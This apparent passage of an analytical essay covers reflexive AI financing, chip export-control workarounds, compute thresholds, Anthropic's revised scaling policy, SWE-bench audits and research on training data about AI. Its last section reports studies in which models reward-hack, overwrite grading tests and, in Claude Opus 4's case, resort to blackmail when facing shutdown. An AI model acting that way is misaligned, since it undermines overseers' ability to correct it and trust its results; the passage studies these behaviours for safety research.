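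A supplier can also pay with its own shares. In February 2026, Meta agreed to buy about $60 billion of chips from AMD. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Meta, Adding It Up*, describes the warrant that AMD gave Meta as part of the deal, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a penny each. Meta earns this right in stages as it buys the chips. If it earned the whole warrant, the chips would cost it much less than $60 billion:

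| AMD's share price | Value of the warrant | Net cost of the chips to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $16 billion | $44 billion |
| $200 | $32 billion | $28 billion |
| $375 | $60 billion | nothing |

AMD's other shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. Accounting rules require AMD to deduct the warrant's value from its revenue, but that value is fixed on the day AMD grants the warrant, so later gains in the share price don't reduce reported sales.

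AMD's deal with Meta is reflexive because investors who expect strong demand for AMD's chips raise its share price, which makes the chips cheaper for Meta. When AMD announced a similar deal with OpenAI in October 2025, its shares rose by almost a quarter in a day. The conglomerates in Soros's account likewise used highly valued shares to pay for growth.

The demand these deals create is easy to exaggerate. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta As It Raises $95* (2026) puts Meta's February agreements with the two chip makers at about $110 billion. The chip makers later agreed to invest $4 billion in Meta, less than 4% of that amount, and Meta has a large advertising business to pay for the rest.

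Developers that depend on outside capital are more exposed. PitchBook (2026) notes that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors and its largest revenue counterparties, so if either pulled back, Anthropic could lose both sales and capital. Computing suppliers also depend on very few customers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) attributes almost nine-tenths of the computing contracts in its tally, by value, to OpenAI and Anthropic.

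### The hundred-day claim

Telecommunications companies laid far more cable in the late 1990s than they could use, partly because many people believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Around 2001, Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T showed in *Internet growth* that this couldn't be right. Traffic that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of almost 17 million between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000, enough for each of 500 million users to receive 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most users had modems that could carry at best 28,000 bits a second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

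Internet traffic had been doubling about once a year. It had doubled roughly every hundred days only for a short time in 1995 and 1996. In a 2010 message to network engineers, Odlyzko explained that executives at UUNET, a large internet carrier, had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network. But in April 1998, as he pointed out in another message, the US Commerce Department cited UUNET for the claim that traffic on the internet as a whole doubled every hundred days.

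In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the carrier Level 3, told financial analysts that such growth proved the supply of fibre couldn't keep up with demand. Equipment makers helped finance their customers' building, much as chip makers do now. Lucent alone had promised roughly $8 billion. After the crash, estimates of the share of American long-distance fibre in use were often below 5%. That figure exaggerates the waste, since digging the trench is the expensive part and it makes sense to lay spare fibre while the trench is open.

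Building the cable did not make the traffic forecast come true. Odlyzko had records for a link between the United States and a Swiss academic network. After the link's owners tripled its capacity at the end of 1998, traffic grew faster for a short time and then returned to its usual rate, which averaged 88% a year over almost five years.

AI could turn out differently, because more computing can improve the product, whereas more cable mostly made the internet faster. But investors can still confuse capacity with use. Developers have ordered computing under contracts worth $1.57 trillion, by AIStockWire's tally, and nobody yet knows how much of that computing their customers will pay for.

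### Official warnings

In October 2025 the Bank of England said share prices looked stretched, especially for technology companies focused on AI, and the risk of a sharp fall had increased. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said valuations were heading towards the levels of the internet boom. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, considered it an important difference from that boom that the highly valued AI companies had earnings. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points.

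None of these warnings gave a date, so the further rise in American share prices in 2026 doesn't refute them.

In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought the boom might end in a crash like the one in 2000 but was unlikely to cause a financial crisis, because companies weren't paying for it with debt. Over the next year, they began to rely more on borrowing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* reports that Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, borrowed another $10 billion in November at interest rates of 7–8.5%.

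Still, $218 billion is less than 1% of American GDP. In the research on financial crises, the danger zone for business debt began at a rise of about nine percentage points of GDP over three years. AI borrowing would have to grow enormously to cause such a rise on its own, although lenders could lose a lot of money well before then.

### Does revenue justify the spending?

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that the investment might pay off. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that the company had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). So its models earn far more than they cost to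 run, before counting the cost of training them.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, while the company's revenue in the third quarter ran at about $68 billion a year. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company must make many of these payments even if customers leave, which they can do at any time. But revenue would have to grow by only about half to match the $103 billion, and it grew by 45% in the third quarter alone, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The contracts look affordable if anything like that growth continues for another year, but dangerous if it stops.

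The case for OpenAI is weaker and rests more on unnamed sources. Its finance chief said publicly that annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was close to $50 billion at the end of September. The Journal's sources put it at about the same level two months later, nearly 20% below the company's outlook. In late September, investors had heard a figure of $70 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) says the difference was blamed on partners' gross revenue, meaning sales before partners take their share. Unnamed sources also expect OpenAI to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026.

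Growth in cloud computing seems to support the optimists too, though it is weaker evidence than revenue from the businesses and people who use the models. Google's cloud revenue rose by 103% in the year to the third quarter and Microsoft's Azure grew by 48%, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. But OpenAI and Anthropic are large cloud customers, and some of what they pay came from investors, including the cloud companies themselves.

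### What belief can and can't change

Investors' belief in AI has given developers more computing power. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure but had revenue of $1.16 billion, so investors must have covered about half of the cost. Since more computing power improves models, this money probably brought better models sooner, though how much sooner is unknown.

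A general fall in technology shares would be a useful test of whether investors' belief in AI improves the technology itself. It should hurt developers that depend on outside investors more than Google, which can draw on its advertising business. If those developers then bought less computing and their models fell behind over the next year or two, that would be good evidence that belief had been improving AI. If share prices fell by half while computing kept growing and models kept improving as before, belief had mainly been changing share prices.

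Share prices can move without any change in the technology. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on a Wednesday in November, and they opened about a third higher the next day, at $111.50, without a comparable improvement in its models.

Confidence in AI also can't quickly increase the supply of electricity or memory chips. Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it had lost confidence. New power plants and grid connections often take years. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a new factory usually takes at least two years to build. In October 2025 SK Hynix said that customers had already claimed its entire output for 2026. When supply is fixed, extra spending mostly raises prices. If spending on memory and its price both rise by 50%, developers get no more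 memory. Tests of the loop should therefore measure chips and gigawatts as well as dollars.

These limits also weaken the loop. Suppose a forecast raises expected revenue by 10%, and investors respond by funding 8% more spending. Because prices rise, the money buys only 4% more computing, and the resulting improvement in models raises expected revenue by another 1%. If each round is a tenth as large as the one before, the total increase is

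$$\frac{10\%}{1 - 0.1} \approx 11.1\%$$

The loop then adds only about one percentage point to the original 10%. If the first round had instead raised expected revenue by another 8%, and each later round had been 80% as large as the one before, the total increase would have been 50%. Nobody has measured the real ratio between rounds, and it may well rise as new power plants and memory factories open.

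## Rules and benchmarks that AI developers adapt to

The supply of AI chips also depends on governments. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which chips companies may sell to China by setting limits on their measurable features. A chip maker can respond by designing a chip that falls just below the limits, much as a bank can offer a kind of deposit that official statistics don't count.

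Following Robert Lucas's critique, we can ask which relation a rule depended on and whether that relation still held once people knew the rule. The same question applies to laws that single out AI models by the computation used to train them, to a company's promise to pause, and to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. China deliberately combines civilian and military industry, so officials couldn't easily tell which buyers intended such uses. They therefore restricted chips by performance and said they would refuse most licence applications by default.

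A chip needed a licence if it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more (Covington, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing*, 2022) and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

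Nvidia was offering a substitute for Chinese customers within about a month, and designed others later:

| Chip | Offered from | Processing score | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 600 | none |
| A800 | November 2022 | 4,992 | 400 | 600 for data exchange |
| H800 | 2023 | about 15,800 | 400 | 600 for data exchange |
| H20 | 2024 | 2,368 | 900 | 2,400 for processing |

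The limit on data exchange relied on the fact that developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly send one another results. If each training step on the A100 takes 100 milliseconds of calculation and 30 milliseconds of waiting for data, and the wait grows to 45 milliseconds on the A800, the step takes about 12% longer. Programmers can recover some of that time by sending data while the chips are still calculating. The A800 was therefore somewhat worse than the A100 for training, but still very useful.

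In October 2023 officials dropped the test of how fast a chip exchanged data. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the new limits to cover the A800 and H800. A chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, however slow its connection, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (its score divided by its area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density rule was meant to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". A quarter of Nvidia's H100 would score only about 3,950, but its density would be about 19, the same as the whole chip's, so it would still need a licence.

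Weaker chips faced a second set of limits, one of which began at a score of 2,400. The H20 scored 2,368. The 2023 limits didn't cover memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Faster memory helps when a model is answering users, because the chip spends much of that time fetching data from memory. Developers later found that models gave much better answers if they reasoned for longer first, so the H20 became more valuable even though it was poor for training.

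In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, partly because of the chip's memory. It reversed course in July. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of more powerful chips case by case, with limits on processing and memory speed and a cap on shipments relative to a company's American sales.

The A800 is an unusually clear reaction to a rule, since nobody would otherwise want an A100 with a slower connection. The H20's score, 1.3% below a limit, is hard to explain any other way. But a change in how developers used chips also weakened the 2023 rule, and that change would have happened without export controls.

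### Did scarcity make Chinese developers efficient?

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months. Its engineers set aside part of each chip for communication and limited how many machines each piece of data could go to. Some observers concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become efficient.

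DeepSeek designed some of these methods around the H800's slow connection. But developers everywhere want cheaper training, so much of the efficiency would probably have come anyway. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was about in line with the existing trend, though he runs a competitor and supports the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

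The controls could have made Chinese developers more efficient and still slowed them down. Suppose they halve the computing that a developer can buy, and its engineers respond by getting 30% more out of each chip. The developer can then do $0.5 \times 1.3 = 0.65$ times as much as before. If it publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did, an American rival can adopt them and do 1.3 times as much, which is still twice as much as the Chinese developer. Nobody has measured the real figures, but in this example the engineers would have to double the work they get from each chip to make up for losing half of them.

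V3 is also weak evidence about the later rules, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. A better test would compare Chinese developers with small developers elsewhere that were short of money but free to buy any chip. If the Chinese developers improved their efficiency faster, the controls would be a likely reason.

The 2022 rule also restricted the machines that make advanced chips and the help that Americans could give to Chinese chip factories. These restrictions are probably harder to get around, because slowing down a chip's connection doesn't help a factory that lacks the machines to make the chip. They also give China a strong reason to develop its own machines, though that takes many years. A cap on total shipments has a different advantage, since it limits the computing power that buyers can assemble from chips of any design.

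### Thresholds for training computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above $10^{26}$, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Laws in California and New York also use the $10^{26}$ threshold.

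Lawmakers chose computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more of it had generally been more capable. They didn't have to agree on a test for dangerous abilities. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training text. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

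$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is a third of the EU's threshold. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was about as good as GPT-4o, a later and better model than the original GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train the original GPT-4, so it was over the threshold even though it was weaker than V3.

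Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a level that required $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, would have required about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ by August 2025, when the EU's duties for these models took effect.

Computation used when a model answers questions further weakens the link between training computation and capability. Suppose letting a model reason ten times as long improves its answers as much as using five times the computation in training. A model trained with $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations could then match one trained with $4 \times 10^{25}$ and remain below the EU's threshold, because the extra reasoning doesn't count as training.

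There is no public evidence that any developer has deliberately kept a model below one of these thresholds. DeepSeek had a simpler reason to keep V3 small, since reaching $10^{25}$ operations with the same chips would have taken almost six months. Developers also gain little by staying below the thresholds, because the laws require things like safety frameworks and reports but don't forbid larger models. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant said they had seen support for reporting duties tied to computation but almost none for limits on the size of training runs.

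Economists look for this kind of avoidance in tax records by checking whether an unusual number of people report incomes just below a tax threshold. The H20 chip fits that pattern. The test is harder to apply to models because many developers no longer disclose how much computation they use. An outside estimate that could be off by a factor of two can't be used to distinguish a model at $9 \times 10^{24}$ from one at $1.1 \times 10^{25}$.

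On this evidence, the computation thresholds have become less accurate mainly because of technical improvements that would have happened anyway. But if the American chip controls made developers more efficient, they also made the thresholds slightly less useful.

Some of the laws allow for this. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users, and it can change the threshold. Its guidelines of July 2025 also count computation used to produce artificial training data. California reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments regulate companies according to how much they spend on AI research. A large company wouldn't escape such a rule by training more efficiently, but the rule might not cover a small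 company with a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards in place, and would pause if it didn't have them. The policy could work only if tests could show when a model had crossed a threshold and the company still wanted to keep its promise at that point.

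The tests were much less clear than Anthropic had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. In May 2025 the company introduced the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, as a precaution.

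The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such a finding would have led to very costly safeguards or a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. The decision may well have been correct, but an outsider can't tell whether the prospect of those safeguards or a pause influenced it.

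Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, also wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that staff who think a safeguard is unreasonable may comply with its wording and ignore its purpose. He thought Anthropic couldn't protect its next generation of models from state-backed attackers in time without slowing down drastically or pausing, perhaps for years.

Anthropic dropped the general promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires a delay in two situations:

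- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

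The company's reason was that if careful developers pause alone, careless ones will set the pace. But suppose several companies with similar models all adopted this policy. Each would have to keep strong safeguards if they all had them and could see this, but nobody would have to pause if none had them. As with Obstfeld's two currency traders, what each company does depends on what it thinks the others are doing, and nothing in the policy would move them from the bad outcome to the good one.

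The old promise was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Critics in the LessWrong discussion objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the policy at will, and one said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy binding. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word.

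Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott identified it in government policy in 1977. A promise can be sensible when a government makes it but hard to keep later, and people who foresee this won't believe the promise. Promising to pause was easy for Anthropic in 2023, when the hardest thresholds were far away. By 2026 an executive was saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

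The policy did change some behaviour while it was in force. Karnofsky believes that without it, Anthropic would not have made it so hard to get help with chemical and biological weapons from its models. His claim is credible because he admits the policy's failures, though he is judging his own project. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months, but the British government had also asked developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was only one of the reasons.

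Dropping the promise may not have made a pause less likely. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause under the old policy. In the July 2026 version of the new policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even when the policy doesn't require a delay. A forecaster would therefore have learned little from either policy about whether the company would pause.

Williams and Freund suggest commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff working on safety goals, or board approval before releasing a model above a certain level of ability. The board approval rule would still need a reliable test of ability. Anthropic wants independent bodies to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. This would take the decision away from the company that bears the consequences, but it would probably require government action, which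 Anthropic says has been slow.

### The audits of SWE-bench

Benchmarks are voluntary, but developers have good reason to aim for high scores because customers and investors compare them. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. For each problem, the model gets the project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix. The fix must pass tests that the model can't see. People who used the scores assumed that models with higher scores were better at programming.

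OpenAI had released this version of the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

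| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% | The tests look for a function with a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original change fixed three faults, but the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, so a model at 80.9% had almost no room to improve. The tests had been faulty from the start, so this isn't a case of people adapting to a target. The faults began to matter when models could solve most of the other problems.

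Contamination, in which a model has seen the problems or their solutions in training, raises scores. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini did so from a problem's identification number alone.

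Developers train on public code because it makes models better at programming, so contamination can happen even if nobody cares about the score. Goodhart's law applies only if developers treat the benchmark as a target, for example by choosing training data or methods that raise the score more than they improve programming in general. Commercial pressure has probably led some developers to do this, but OpenAI's audits contain no evidence of it.

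Researchers could check whether developers targeted the benchmark by testing models on problems from similar projects outside it. Ordinary contamination should help about equally with both sets, since developers train on public code of all kinds. If models did clearly better on the benchmark's 12 projects, that would suggest targeting, although people also discuss those projects more online, and models learn from the discussions.

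OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

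The best score, 80.3%, is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many faults. In the first review, 4.1% of the tasks had tests weak enough to let a wrong answer pass, and about 23% had other faults. If that 23% were really impossible, no model could score above about 77%. The best model must have solved some of them, perhaps by guessing the missing requirements or remembering the original fix, or because the tasks weren't quite impossible. OpenAI had found much less contamination in this benchmark than in the older one.

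Broken tasks also can't explain the 57-point rise, because they were in the benchmark throughout. The remaining explanations are contamination, deliberate optimisation and better programming by the models. Models were improving on other measures at the same time, so better programming surely accounts for part of the rise, but the audit doesn't show how much.

OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new problems specifically for testing models, and it earlier recommended keeping such problems private. Both measures should reduce contamination and make tests fairer. But outsiders can't check a private benchmark, and experts needed several rounds of review to find the faults in the public ones. Benchmark makers could partly combine the advantages of private and public tests by using each set of problems privately for a year and then publishing it. Others could then check the old scores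 while developers face new problems.

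## Descriptions of AI in AI training data

Developers who train models on public text collect both benchmark problems and what people have written about AI, including science fiction, news of failures and researchers' warnings about systems that deceive their makers. If a model learns from this text how an AI behaves, a description of AI could help bring about the behavior it describes, like a self-fulfilling prediction. The philosopher Ian Hacking studied for decades how descriptions change people, and critics of his theory had already asked whether it applies only to people.

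### Hacking's looping effects

In Hacking's looping effect, a classification changes the people classified, so the classification must change too. His main example, in *Rewriting the Soul* (1995), was multiple personality. In 1972 psychiatrists considered it a curiosity, with fewer than a dozen cases reported in the previous fifty years. By 1986 an estimated 6,000 patients had the diagnosis. The first of these patients usually had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17.

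Hacking thought that unhappy people learned from books, television and their therapists how someone with multiple personality disorder behaves, and began to understand their own lives in those terms. Therapists then looked for further personalities and found them. The new patients no longer fit the old description, so experts revised it, and in 1994 American psychiatrists renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder.

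He called classifications like this "interactive kinds" and contrasted them with "indifferent kinds" such as quarks, which behave the same way whatever physicists call them. A label can affect people who don't understand it. A young child with autism may never have heard the word, but her parents and teachers treat her differently because of the diagnosis, and that can change how she behaves.

The anthropologist Mary Douglas offered bacteria as a counterexample. Doctors classify some bacteria as dangerous and attack them with antibiotics, and the survivors are resistant. Hacking replied that the bacteria change without knowing how doctors have classified them. The philosopher Rachel Cooper argued in 2004 that this is only a difference in mechanism and doesn't make human classifications fundamentally different. Jonathan Tsou argued in 2007 that disorders such as schizophrenia have a stable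 biological basis, which limits how far patients' reactions can change them.

The evidence for looping is also hard to interpret. Diagnoses can increase because more doctors have heard of a disorder, even if no patient has changed. That wouldn't explain why the number of personalities per patient rose, but therapists' encouraging patients to produce them might.

### What changes with a language model

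A language model falls somewhere between Hacking's patients and Douglas's bacteria. It is first pretrained on a very large body of text, where it learns to predict the next word. If AI systems in that text often resist being shut down, the model learns that resistance is a likely continuation. Developers then use post-training to turn the model into an assistant, and usually tell it that it is an AI. If someone threatens to shut it down, it may resist because it connects the words "you are an AI" with what it has read about AIs. This can happen even if it doesn't understand that the text was about systems like itself, or has no view of itself.

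The loop also takes longer for models than for people. A patient can read about her disorder and change, but a model has finished pretraining before anyone can write about how it behaves, so text about one model mainly affects its successors.

In 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote an essay warning of "self-fulfilling misalignment". He worried that writing about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, might help to produce it. If he is right, safety researchers' work could contribute to the problem.

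### Documents about cheating

One of the first experiments on this came from Anthropic in January 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They used a language model to write two sets of documents, one describing Anthropic's Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other saying it never did this. Both sets discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it.

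The researchers then continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, and gave them tasks with some temptation to cheat, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with known faults. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. One of the other models didn't get worse after the first set, and the researchers don't know why.

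Serious cheating stayed rare. A smaller model tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases after training on the first set, versus 0.02% without it. Realistic post-training reduced this to zero, or close enough that the difference could be chance. Some milder effects survived, such as giving users the political answers they seemed to want, but they were much weaker and depended on the type of post-training. Hu and colleagues also used up to 150 million tokens of text about a single trait, far more concentrated than anything on the internet.

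### Models pretrained from scratch

Hu and colleagues started with models already trained on ordinary web text, so they couldn't measure that text's effect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their own models from scratch for *Alignment Pretraining*. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and cost about $35,000. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, better material, a stage known as midtraining.

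They compared four versions. The first learned from ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI, as well as documents that mentioned robots or similar beings alongside words such as "kills" or "evil". This removed about 9% of the web text, which they replaced with other documents. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added. These documents described AI that misbehaved in one case and AI that behaved well in the other.

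To score the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on AI safety writing. Each question describes a situation and offers a good action and a bad one. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model chooses between making its successor loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model chooses the bad action, averaged over eight ways of presenting the questions, half of which reverse the order of the answers.

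The invented documents were based on the same questions. For each of 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, language models wrote thousands of news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction stories about an AI in a similar situation. In each document, the AI takes either the good action or the bad one, and the document explains why. The documents numbered almost 15 million. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on a textbook, so that they could check whether the effect carried over to new questions.

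| Text about AI | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. All four versions then went through the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, the gap between the ordinary model and the one trained on these documents had narrowed from 36 points to 22, and the benefit of filtering had shrunk from 14 points to 4.

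The documents about misbehaving AI had a more puzzling effect. They made the model slightly more misaligned at first, but after post-training it was less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out. Timing seems to matter, though. When they added such documents only in the last 1% of training, misalignment rose to 74%, and it was still 46% after post-training. This is the study's clearest sign that bad descriptions of AI can do lasting harm. But ordinary web text about AI is spread throughout pretraining, so this result is a poor guide to the effect of that text.

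### How much the scores can show

A model that answered at random would score 50%, as would one that always chose the first answer, because the order is reversed half the time. The ordinary model's 45% is close to this, and it had the strongest tendency to favour one position. Some of its disadvantage compared with the filtered model may therefore come from how it handles multiple-choice questions rather than from its training data about AI. Favouring one position can't explain scores as far from 50% as 9% or 74%.

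The invented documents also matched the questions closely. The textbook questions are a useful check, but they cover many of the same dilemmas. Less targeted material, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well. The models may have learned how an AI should answer a safety researcher's question without becoming better in character generally. When Tice and colleagues later trained all four models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and the documents about well-behaved AI gave no consistent protection.

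Models of this size can't carry out long tasks, so the study measures which action they choose in written scenarios. It also trained each version only once, so it is hard to know how much the scores would vary by chance. The team's December 2025 summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that further training on harmless material moved the models back towards their scores before post-training, but the February 2026 version found no such reversal.

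### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI, a second on documents about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems, without any safety training.

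On the multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In most conversation tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. In one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. The copies did not differ significantly on average in tests where they had to carry out tasks, such as programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document about misalignment may simply make the subject more prominent to the model.

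Anthropic had more success two months later. Its Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test in which it faced being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that post-training had mostly failed to discourage this behaviour, rather than accidentally encouraging it. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the blackmail test let the model act by using software tools. They think that the model, in this unfamiliar situation, treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining.

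They have two main pieces of evidence. First, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. Second, further training an experimental model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later training.

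Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This claim goes further than the experiments, which show that good stories helped but not that bad stories about AI caused the problem. A model could also have learned blackmail from thrillers in which cornered people resort to it. A better test would be to pretrain a large model without the bad stories about AI, as Tice and colleagues did with a small one.

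In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how easily later training can undo what such documents teach. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships. Some models got documents about dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, and others got documents about dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice.

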